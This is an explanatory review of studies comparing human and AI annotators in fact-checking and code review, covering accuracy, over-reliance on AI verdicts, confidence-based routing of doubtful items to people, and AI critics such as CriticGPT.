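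| Round | Experts' task | Accuracy | Claims needing work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Label alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | Audit SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | Audit DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | Audit DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The experts' accuracy improved a lot, mostly in the first audit. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, and the experts did not beat that until the second audit, and then by only two claims. In the third, they got 130 of the 143 claims right. Only 23 claims were true, so they must have caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors, for a false approval rate of at most 11%.

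Building the full dataset, which also includes 323 claims from five computer science reports, took more than 400 expert hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. The audits took less expert time than the initial labelling because there were fewer claims to settle and each took less time. Based on the shares in the table, a disputed claim took just over half as long as an initial check in the first audit, and about 30% as long in the later audits.

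A buyer could also audit only some of the disputes. When the researchers replayed their data with a random 75% of disputes audited in each round, final accuracy was 89.5%, almost the same as with all of them audited. With 25% audited, it was 76.2%. Requiring an AI auditor to agree with the expert before changing a label raised accuracy slightly in the second round and lowered it slightly in the third.

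Huang and colleagues also traced what happened when an expert and a verifier were right or wrong about the same claim. The percentages below are theirs and match the accuracy in the first audit. The claim counts follow from those percentages and the total of 143 claims.

| Expert alone | AI verifier | Expert after the audit | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right: the AI corrected the expert | 22.4% | 32 |
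| Wrong | Right | Wrong: the expert rejected good advice | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right: the expert resisted bad advice | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong: the AI misled the expert | 2.8% | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

The verifier alone was right on 104 claims, or 73%. The experts did better after the audit because they usually recognised which side had the stronger evidence. They accepted 32 of the 40 corrections they needed and resisted 19 of the 23 wrong suggestions, abandoning a correct label in the other four cases.

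The last row is more worrying. The expert and the verifier were both wrong on 16 claims, and the audit fixed none of them because only a disagreement starts an audit. If both gave simple supported-or-unsupported verdicts, they agreed on 80 claims, and one in five of those agreed labels was wrong. Without the hidden claims, nobody would have had a reason to recheck them. A later, stronger verifier can correct such mistakes, but only if it disagrees with the existing label.

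The experiment doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from the AI. The experts returned to the same claims up to three times, and a second look might have helped even without a verifier. Testing this would take a control group that rechecked its own labels for the same amount of time. The verifiers also got stronger from round to round, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a better verifier from that of another audit. The researchers resampled the 15 reports and estimated the gain from the second audit to the third at 4.9 points, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 7.9, so one or two unusual reports are unlikely to explain it.

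The hidden claims may also have favoured the AI. The true ones had already passed a language model's check against the cited source, and that check would have removed many true claims that models tend to get wrong. The false ones were mostly small changes to sentences about published papers, which a verifier that can open those papers should be able to notice. Both points might make AI assistance look more useful than it would be on naturally occurring errors, though neither explains why the experts did so badly alone.

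Huang and colleagues used the audited labels to compare several verifiers on all 621 claims. The last column of the next table is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which together imply that about 61% of the claims were true.

| Verifier | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| SAFE (GPT-4.1) | 55.9% | 41% | about 20% |
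| GPT-Researcher (GPT-4.1) | 69.1% | 99% | about 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 83.4% | 88% | about 23% |
| DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 87.2% | 92% | about 20% |

SAFE splits a text into small facts and searches the web for each. It accepted few false claims but also rejected most of the true ones, so it scored lower than a verifier that accepts everything. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepted nearly every claim, true or false. DeepFact-Eval scored much higher on true and false claims combined, but it cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, compared with $0.18 for GPT-Researcher. Checking ten related claims at once reduced its cost to $0.21 per claim and its accuracy to 76.3%.

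DeepFact-Eval had an advantage in this comparison because experts had revised the labels after reading its evidence. It still makes mistakes that a specialist would notice. One report listed Natural Questions, whose questions are mostly single-step, among datasets that require multi-step reasoning. DeepFact-Eval confirmed that the cited paper used the dataset but missed that the report had described it wrongly.

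Datasets that DeepFact-Eval did not help label offer a more independent test. Its labels matched 84.6% of those in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82% of those in Factcheck-Bench, which covers answers by language models. In ExpertQA, where specialists had judged AI answers in their own fields, it disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Huang and colleagues gave 30 of those disputed claims to other experts, who could use search engines and language models but saw neither the original label nor DeepFact-Eval's verdict. These experts agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28 of the claims.

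After similar reviews, the researchers raised the AI's estimated accuracy to 94.7% on SciFact and 93% on Factcheck-Bench. These estimates are probably too high because the reviewers looked only at disagreements. They could find cases where the AI was right and the original label was wrong, but not cases where both were wrong. Still, the ExpertQA result suggests that many of the human labels were wrong, which is a problem for anyone who uses such labels to decide whether a model can replace people.

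### The alternative annotator test

Many developers want to know whether a model can replace their raters but have no known answers to test it against. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for this case. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. For each person in turn, the developer then checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the other people.

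For each comparison, the developer calculates the share of items on which the model matches the remaining people at least as well as the excluded person does, and the share on which the excluded person matches them at least as well as the model does. Because models are cheaper, the model's share may be lower by a margin called ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd raters. A statistical test, corrected for multiple comparisons, then determines whether the model's shortfall is reliably smaller than ε. If the model passes against at least half of the people, the developer can justify using it.

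Suppose that on 100 items the model does better than one expert on 15, the expert does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the model scores 0.80 and the expert 0.85, a shortfall of 0.05. The model passes this comparison with ε at 0.2 (p is about 0.007) but fails with ε at 0.1, because 100 items are too few to rule out a true shortfall of more than 0.1.

Small panels are common. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), a study of how models answer questions, used a reference panel of three graduate students in language processing, who labelled one set of 74 items and another of 72. With a panel of three, the model has to win against at least two members.

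The original procedure requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is difficult when hundreds of crowd raters each label a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after. A model passes if the resulting increase in disagreement is reliably below 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

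Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Results depended heavily on the task, so a pass on one kind of item is weak evidence that a model will pass on another. They advise against using the test when human agreement, corrected for chance, is below 0.2, because even a model that labels at random can pass when agreement is very low.

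Both versions measure how closely a model agrees with human annotators, which is useful only if the annotators are usually right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a model that copies the majority vote gets the best possible score. If the majority is wrong, a more accurate model scores lower for disagreeing with it.

In a hypothetical set of 100 factual claims, 20 are false. Three raters all accept the same 14 false claims and label the other 86 correctly. A model that labels all 100 correctly disagrees with the raters on those 14 and never fits the group better than any rater does. It therefore falls 0.14 short of each rater and fails with ε at 0.1, and even at 0.2 once the developer corrects for the three comparisons. A model that repeats all 14 mistakes passes easily. The newer version would also reject the accurate model, because the allowed tolerance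 shrinks to zero when the raters agree completely.

The test works much better on easier material. In CIFAR-10H, people labeled small photographs of animals and vehicles whose correct labels are known, and they were 94% accurate. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on this dataset. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But DeepFact's experts missed at least 28% of the planted errors when they worked alone, so their majority vote would be a much less reliable guide.

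Calderon and colleagues recommend using experts as the reference panel wherever possible. For a developer who can afford only one expert, they offer a variant that treats the expert's labels as the correct answers and requires the model to match them more closely than non-experts do. This avoids copying the crowd's mistakes, but the expert's mistakes still count as correct answers. For long factual answers or complex code, it is safer to give people and models the same hidden items and compare their false approval rates. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with people. Planted errors can expose these shared errors, at least the kinds that the tester thought to include.

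## People and AI annotators on factual claims: who is more accurate and how to combine them

### The SAFE study

In March 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind announced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), an AI annotator that they said checked facts better than people did. Later projects such as DeepFact still use it as a baseline.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps a language model follows to fact-check an answer. The model splits the answer into individual facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "It opened in 1916" becomes "The Panama Canal opened in 1916". The model then discards facts irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it writes a Google search query and reads the results. It does this five times by default, then decides whether the results support the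 fact.

The DeepMind team compared SAFE with human raters on roughly 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, their labels matched 72% of the time. The team examined 100 of the disagreements and concluded that SAFE was right in 76. SAFE also cost about one-twentieth as much as the raters. The team called such performance "superhuman", but Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field, replied that this might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

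These figures show how far SAFE was ahead, but not how accurate it was. SAFE and the raters disagreed on 28% of the facts. If SAFE was right in 76% of those cases and the raters in the rest, SAFE was about 15 points more accurate. Its overall accuracy also depends on the other 72% of facts, where both may have made the same mistake. If every label they agreed on was right, SAFE was 93% accurate and the raters 79%. If one in five of those labels was wrong, as in the first DeepFact audit, the figures fall to 79% and 64%.

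Zhao and colleagues later tested SAFE on 786 facts from AI-written biographies. Three annotators with free use of the internet checked each fact, and SAFE matched their majority vote 84.5% of the time. Without parallel processing, SAFE took nearly 29 minutes to check one answer, at a cost of $0.49. They also criticise SAFE's relevance filter, which can remove facts that belong in the answer, and its repeated searches, which often return duplicates or misleading snippets. Their own system, BAFE, reads a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only for facts that the page doesn't support. It matched the annotators on 89.3% of the facts, took about seven minutes per answer and cost $0.07. Biographies suit a method that starts with Wikipedia, so BAFE's lead might be smaller on other subjects.

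*ElementCheck* (2026) describes successors to SAFE that still split an answer into parts, search for evidence and combine the verdicts. *EAVer* (2026) introduces an annotator that runs fewer searches by reusing evidence across related claims.

### Crowd raters against a trained AI annotator

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini (then Bard) gave to real users in ordinary conversations in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, states that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three raters with special training in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote became the known answer.

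The human annotators tested were 475 crowd raters recruited through the website Prolific. After completing a short tutorial and a quiz, they judged one sentence at a time and could see the whole answer and use the web. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average.

The researchers compared them with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro they had fine-tuned on worked examples by trained raters. The model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotes, explains what the quotes imply for each claim and then rates the sentence. A sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it does.

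Individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6% and the AI annotator 87.7%. An appendix lists the majority vote at 84.7%, which would reduce the AI's lead from seven points to three.

The AI had some advantages. It had learned from trained fact-checkers, while the crowd raters had only the tutorial. The researchers also marked people wrong when they answered "can't confidently assess", whereas the AI always gave a verdict. We can therefore infer little from this result about how professional fact-checkers would compare. We also can't work out anyone's false approval rate from the accuracy figures.

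### Routing doubtful sentences to people

An annotator that is worse overall can still be better on some items. To find those items, Jain and colleagues measured how consistent the AI was. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average. They used the majority verdict as the AI's label and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs rate a sentence accurate, the label is "accurate" and the confidence is 61%.

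Confidence-based routing keeps the AI's label when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the remaining sentences to people. The researchers set the threshold at 62%, so a sentence with 20 matching outputs out of 33 would go to people and one with 21 would stay with the AI. On the 280 sentences sent to people, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd's majority vote 71.3%. In a later round, raters could see evidence that the AI had found, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

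| | Sentences | Right: AI alone | Right: AI plus unassisted people | Right: AI plus people with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| Confidence of 62% or less | 280 | 169 | 200 | 237 |
| Total | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) | 1,750 (91.2%) |

The published figure for the last column is 91.3%, and the small difference comes from rounding. The gain from routing is

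gain = s × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy)

where s is the share of sentences that go to people, and both accuracies are for those sentences only. In this experiment s was 14.6%. Unassisted people were 10.8 points better than the AI, which raised the total by 1.6 points. People with evidence were 24 points better, which raised it by 3.5.

Raising the threshold sends more sentences to people, eventually including some that the AI judges better than people do. With unassisted raters, routing stopped helping at a threshold of about 74%.

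Wages for the human ratings would be modest. Raters with evidence labelled 14.8 sentences an hour, so five ratings for each of 280 sentences would take about 95 hours. At GlobalLogic's starting rate of $16 an hour, that comes to about $1,500. Five unassisted ratings for each of the 1,918 sentences would take about 380 hours at the first wave's rate of 25.2 sentences an hour, and would cost about $6,100. A buyer would also have to pay for 50 runs of the AI on every sentence.

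Routing can't fix errors that the AI makes confidently. About 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes were in sentences that stayed with the AI, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. A buyer can also estimate how common these mistakes are by having people check a random sample of the confident labels. In this experiment, a sample of 200 would have contained about 15 errors.

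Other models' confidence may be much less informative. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) includes a task on recognising empathy in which one model's confidence was at least 0.9 on 78% of items. Only 38% of those labels were right, against a base rate of 37% for the whole task. Empathy is harder to define than factual accuracy, and confidence still helped to rank items on most of the other tasks. Even so, a buyer should test a model's confidence against known answers before relying on it.

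Disagreement can also be used to choose what people check, as in the DeepFact audits. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on historical documents, uses agreement between independent models instead of one model's confidence.

### What to show the raters

Raters who receive only the doubtful sentences could still use the AI's research. But the AI is often wrong on these sentences, so a rater who trusts it too much may do worse than one who works alone. Jain and colleagues tested which kinds of help cause this over-reliance.

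They divided crowd raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. The table gives the accuracy of single raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences, both overall and by whether the AI's verdict was right. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
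|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right, adding about 25 correct answers over 280 labels, and did the most harm when it was wrong, losing about 18. Quoted evidence added only about 14 but lost none. Even when the AI's verdict was wrong, its quotes could be relevant and true, and a rater could draw a better conclusion from them.

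Adding the AI's confidence score did not prevent over-reliance. Raters who saw a verdict and a confidence score but no reasoning also did significantly worse when the AI was wrong. For raters who saw only the verdict, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. These drops occurred even though both the instructions and the interface warned raters that the AI could be mistaken.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't help much either. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they scored at least 80%. Unassisted raters who were offered the bonus did better on sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but overall accuracy did not rise significantly. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

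At the rates in the table, showing raters the AI's verdict along with the evidence is the best choice only when the AI is right on about 74% to 76% of sentences, assuming that raters would respond in the same way on easier sentences. Below that range, showing only the evidence works better, and above it, the AI alone is more accurate than a single rater with either kind of help. In a later wave, Jain and colleagues tried different kinds of help at different confidence levels and found no gain over using one kind throughout.

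The harm from verdicts with reasoning is better established than the benefit of evidence. The overall improvement with evidence had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same baseline. If none of them worked and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low. Every kind of help also made raters slower, and showing them only search results slowed them the most.

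Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern earlier in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, where 80 crowd workers used either a search engine or explanations from a language model. The workers relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this problem, but did not significantly beat the search engine. That fits the weak results for opposing arguments in the Google DeepMind experiment, where raters also had twice as much text to read.

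A newer study, *Show me the evidence*, complicates the case against explanations. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowd workers to each judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score and could open two pieces of evidence on the same page. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, the workers chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

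Workers used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Explanations did not significantly change these rates. Workers used 39% of the wrong verdicts when they had an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% with neither. They most often said they had relied on the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 10 to 28% of the time.

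Every group in the experiment had both evidence and a verdict, so it can't measure the effect of either. It also used only eight claims, and workers could easily avoid a doubtful verdict by asking for more research. Still, it suggests that explanations do less harm when the evidence is one click away. But raters in the Google DeepMind experiment also had the evidence, and reasoning with verdicts still misled them. For low-confidence items, quotes without a verdict are therefore safer.

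### When raters improve

The 91.3% total came from a separate round with 264 raters. The researchers invited everyone from the earlier experiments, so many of these raters may have had practice. With evidence, individual raters scored 75.1% on the 280 sentences, and the majority vote scored 84.5%. The researchers compared the 84.5% with the first wave's unassisted vote of 71.3%, so the gain could reflect practice as well as evidence.

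They then ran another wave with the same pool of raters, including a new unassisted group. This time, single unassisted raters scored 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. The next table gives accuracy on the same set, with a threshold of 62% wherever people and the AI share the work.

| Method | Earlier rounds | Later wave |
|---|---|---|
| Single rater, no help | 75.1% | 82.7% |
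| Majority vote, no help | 80.6% | 85.8% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Routing to a majority vote, no help | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Routing to a majority vote, with evidence | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Routing to a majority vote, with the AI's full output | not tested | 88.9% |

Routing low-confidence sentences to human raters was still more accurate than using the AI alone, but giving the raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, single raters without assistance now scored 74.1%, only a point below the earlier group that had evidence. Accuracy fell to 70.0% when raters saw the AI's full output, including its confidence.

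The later majority votes used fewer ratings per sentence, 3.6 instead of 5.5, which may have made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to raters' practice on fact-checking tasks, both the team's own and those of other teams. Weaker raters may also have dropped out. In either case, a buyer should keep an unassisted group alongside the assisted one, because help that works for beginners can become useless or harmful within a few rounds.

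### From single sentences to whole answers

Jain and colleagues judged single sentences because reliable reference labels were easier to collect for them, but a buyer usually needs a label for a whole answer. At 91.3% accuracy, a forty-sentence answer would still have three or four wrong labels on average, compared with about five from the AI alone and ten from a single untrained rater. If the errors were independent, all forty labels would be right less than 3% of the time. Sentence labels also don't cover what an answer leaves out.

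The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on the same sentences they used to report the result, which tends to make a method look more accurate than it is. But the method beat the AI alone across a wide range of thresholds, and the best thresholds in the later wave were between 62% and 75%. This makes it unlikely that the whole gain was luck, although the later wave used the same sentences and AI outputs. A buyer should set the threshold on one batch of known answers and measure accuracy on another.

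The known answers came from people and may contain mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that 276 of 1,749 items from fact-checking datasets (16%) were ambiguous or had the wrong label. An automatic screen first flagged 344 items as possibly ambiguous or mislabelled, and the researchers then reviewed those by hand. They judged that the AI had made a mistake on the other 68.

Jain and colleagues reviewed some of their labels and found them very accurate. But even a modest share of wrong labels could noticeably change the AI's score, because the AI made only 236 apparent errors. If, hypothetically, 5% of the labels were wrong, 96 sentences would be mislabeled, and an annotator who judged all of them correctly would lose five points.

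### Comparisons with newer models

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) compared how well people and GPT-5 found errors in 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers marked errors in each answer section by section, and GPT-5 checked the same sections. Where labels conflicted, general practitioners and fact-checkers separately decided whether the section contained an error. The fact-checkers used published sources. The table shows the share of errors that each annotator found, first according to the general practitioners and then according to the fact-checkers.

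| Annotator | Errors found, judged by doctors | Errors found, judged by fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical professionals | 12% | 11% |
| Students | 22% | 23% |
| AI researchers | 37% | 35% |
| GPT-5, original run | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-5, new runs (median) | 67% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (median) | 59% | 65% |

By these figures, the medical professionals had a false approval rate of almost 90%. They could rely on what they already knew, while students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, which may explain the difference. The three groups also judged different sets of sections, so their ranking is uncertain.

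The gap between people and models is probably smaller than the table suggests. The doctors and fact-checkers reviewed sections that people or GPT-5 had flagged, and nearly half of those flags came from GPT-5 alone. Any error that both missed counts as correct text, which inflates their scores and lowers the score of any other model that notices it. The reviewers also read GPT-5's comments before their final decision, and a persuasive comment could have swayed them. They sometimes counted false references and missing information as errors, although the original instructions did not ask annotators to check references or mark omissions in a section.

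The judges also disagreed with each other, 19% of the time when two doctors reviewed the same section and 33% of the time when two fact-checkers did. Even so, the new GPT-5 runs and the Gemini runs, which had no part in choosing the sections for review, found far more errors than any group of people did.

The study also shows that human labels can badly mislead someone testing an AI annotator. The original annotators unanimously found an error in only six sections. If Cecil and Freedman had used only unanimous labels as the reference, 98% of the errors GPT-5 reported would have counted as false alarms, compared with 10% after the doctors' review. The researchers then applied GPT-5 to MedExpert, an existing expert-labelled dataset. Doctors reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the dataset treated as correct, and found errors in 51. Some of these errors were minor or outside what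 MedExpert was designed to measure.

Even when annotators rated an answer of three or more sections fully accurate overall, at least one section usually had an error.

Other recent comparisons measure agreement with people, which is weaker evidence. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts matched one human annotator's on 90% of 102 claims and another's on 95% of 101. The two annotators agreed on 88% of the 49 claims they both judged. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

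Marking the exact words that are wrong is harder than giving a verdict. In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models mark problems in weather forecasts, football reports, translations and news articles. The models' marks were completely correct 49.5% of the time, and 56.5% of the time for models that reason before they answer. Crowd raters selected through a test did about as well.

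Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, studied which claims models get wrong. They collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against a fixed list of government, news, company and other sources, and marked whether it answered the question directly or only added detail. For example, if a user asks whether ambulances in Japan are free, a claim about the fee is a direct answer and a claim about hospital bills is a detail.

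The models received each claim with text from the page that the annotators had cited, and judged whether the source supported it, contradicted it or did neither. GPT-5.1 matched 74.1% of the human labels and Claude Sonnet 5 matched 74.6%. Always answering "supported" would have matched 53%. These scores aren't comparable with the 87.7% in the Google DeepMind study, which used different sentences and only two labels.

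Both models did worse on direct answers than on details. Sonnet 5 scored 67.0% on direct answers and 77.0% on details, while GPT-5.1 scored 70.7% and 74.7%. Only the gap for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant. An overall score can hide this weakness because details outnumber direct answers by about five to two.

Showing a model the whole answer can also make it approve too many claims. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full response to the prompt, the labels from GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed little, but four smaller open models began to approve almost everything. One of them, when given the deciding passage, labelled 54% of claims as supported before the addition and 93% after it. The models seem to have treated the surrounding answer as evidence for the claim. A buyer who uses a small model to save money should test it with the same context it will be given in use.

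The human labels cost about $7.50 a claim, or $85 for an average answer with 11 claims. Having people check only the claims that answer the question directly would cost about $21 an answer. Errors matter most in those claims, and the models did worst on them. The study can't show whether people are more accurate than models on those claims, because it measured accuracy against the annotators' own labels.

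## People and AI annotators on code: correctness, efficiency, security and the use of critiques

Running a program often shows whether it works, so known answers are easier to get for code than for facts. Two studies in 2024 used such answers to compare people with AI annotators, and people did better in one and worse in the other. Newer models have since replaced the models in both studies, but the results still show which parts of a code review people find hard.

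### Choosing the better of two programs

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodePrefBench, a collection of 1,364 pairs of programs. In 660 pairs, one program was a correct human-written solution and the other was a model's attempt that failed thorough tests. In 352, both programs worked but one was faster, as measured by counting processor instructions. In 207, one program had a security flaw and the other was GPT-4o's repair of it, which an automatic security scanner had confirmed.

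The last 145 pairs were based on developers' preferences. The researchers showed three developers two AI solutions to each of 309 programming tasks, asked which one they would use, and kept only the pairs on which the developers' preferences did not conflict.

Eighteen software developers did the labelling. Two-thirds had computer science degrees and 95% had programmed for more than two years, but they did not specialise in speed or security. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority verdict became its label. Each judgement took 7.8 minutes on average, so a pair took 23.4 minutes of work, which would cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage. A label from Llama 3.1 405B, one of the two best models overall, cost about one-hundredth as much.

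The table shows results for the pairs with known answers. The shares of right and wrong choices, and of ties on correctness and efficiency, were calculated from the published scores and their ranges.

| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' score | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Developers chose the right program | 75.5% | 69.6% | 22.7% |
| Developers called it a tie | 18.8% | 10.6% | 73.9% |
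| Developers chose the wrong program | 5.7% | 19.8% | 3.4% |
| Developers' confidence "very high" | 31.8% | 11.3% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B's score | 68.9% | 78.3% | 99.0% |
| Mistral Large 2's score | 65.8% | 81.2% | 99.5% |

On correctness, the developers beat the best model by 16 points. On efficiency and security, most of the models did better than the developers.

The developers' security score of 59.7% came mostly from ties. One program in every pair was better, so a tie was always a mistake, but the researchers gave it half a point, which is what a guess would earn on average. The developers called 153 of the 207 security pairs a tie. To reach the published score, they must have chosen the right program in 47 pairs and the wrong one in seven, because (47 + 153/2)/207 is 59.7%. They were therefore right in 87% of the pairs where they made a choice, and their main problem was that they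 didn't notice the flaw at all. On efficiency, they seldom called a tie but chose the slower program in a fifth of the pairs.

The developers rated their confidence as "high" or "very high" on every type of task. They were more often very confident about security than about efficiency, although they scored 15 points lower on security. A buyer who used confidence to decide which pairs to send to a specialist would have sent too few security pairs.

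The design may have affected the size of these gaps. The developers could run the programs, while the AI annotators only read them. In the correctness pairs, people had written all the correct programs and models had written all the incorrect ones, so an AI annotator that favoured AI-style code would have lost points. The security pairs may have favoured AI annotators, since GPT-4o wrote the repairs and the scanner looks for known patterns.

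Liu and colleagues also removed the comments from the code, which probably helped the models. When they put the comments back for two models they had trained, accuracy in judging correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. They suspect that reassuring comments made faulty code look better.

### Critiques as help for raters

A rater who overlooks a flaw may still recognise it when someone points it out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this at OpenAI with summaries of long passages. Raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary, without help or with up to eight critiques from a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human writers had hidden on purpose.

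Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with model-written critiques (each ±5 points). The people who had planted the flaws judged 73% of the unassisted raters' objections valid and 71% of the assisted raters', which suggests that assisted raters did not simply accept whatever the model wrote. Critiques barely changed how long raters took. In ordinary AI-written summaries, raters found flaws 54% of the time without critiques and 78% of the time with them.

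Even with the model's help, raters missed more than half of the hidden flaws. They were instructed to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so the model may have helped them more than it would have helped careful readers. The model was also trained on critiques written by the same pool of raters.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to code. They trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to quote parts of a program and comment on what is wrong with them. To test it, they had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code. They could see the bug's description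 but did not know whether a person or a model had written each critique.

The human critiques came from contractors who also produced training data for ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task, which they did 4% of the time. The median critique took them about 50 minutes. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time, and 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself.

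After reading some of the human critiques, McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for the shortfall, in order of importance. People made fewer comments than the models, they sometimes did not know a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. This ranking is the researchers' judgement, which they did not test.

Making more comments is only partly an advantage. A long list of problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented or trivial one. The researchers controlled the length with a search that produced 28 critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of

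r + λ × (number of quoted passages)

where r is a reward model's score for the critique and λ is a bonus for length that the researchers chose. A larger λ gives longer critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for collecting training data.

Contractors also worked in teams with CriticGPT, each starting from a form that already contained its comments. They often left these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were much more complete than those of people alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They contained more invented bugs and nitpicks than unaided people's critiques but fewer than CriticGPT's, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

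CriticGPT was trained on bugs planted in the same way, which gave it an advantage, but ordinary ChatGPT, without this training, also beat the contractors. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform the models, but describe their contractors as typical of those they employ. The programs were usually short, and none of the tasks involved several files. The researchers did not test whether labels made with CriticGPT's help lead to better models.

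Differences between the tasks probably explain why the two 2024 results seem to conflict. The developers in CodePrefBench could run a correct program and a faulty one on the same input and look for a difference. OpenAI's contractors had only one program, which sometimes used an unfamiliar library. People probably did well when a simple test could reveal the answer and worse when they had to think of the problem themselves.

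### Short functions in 2026

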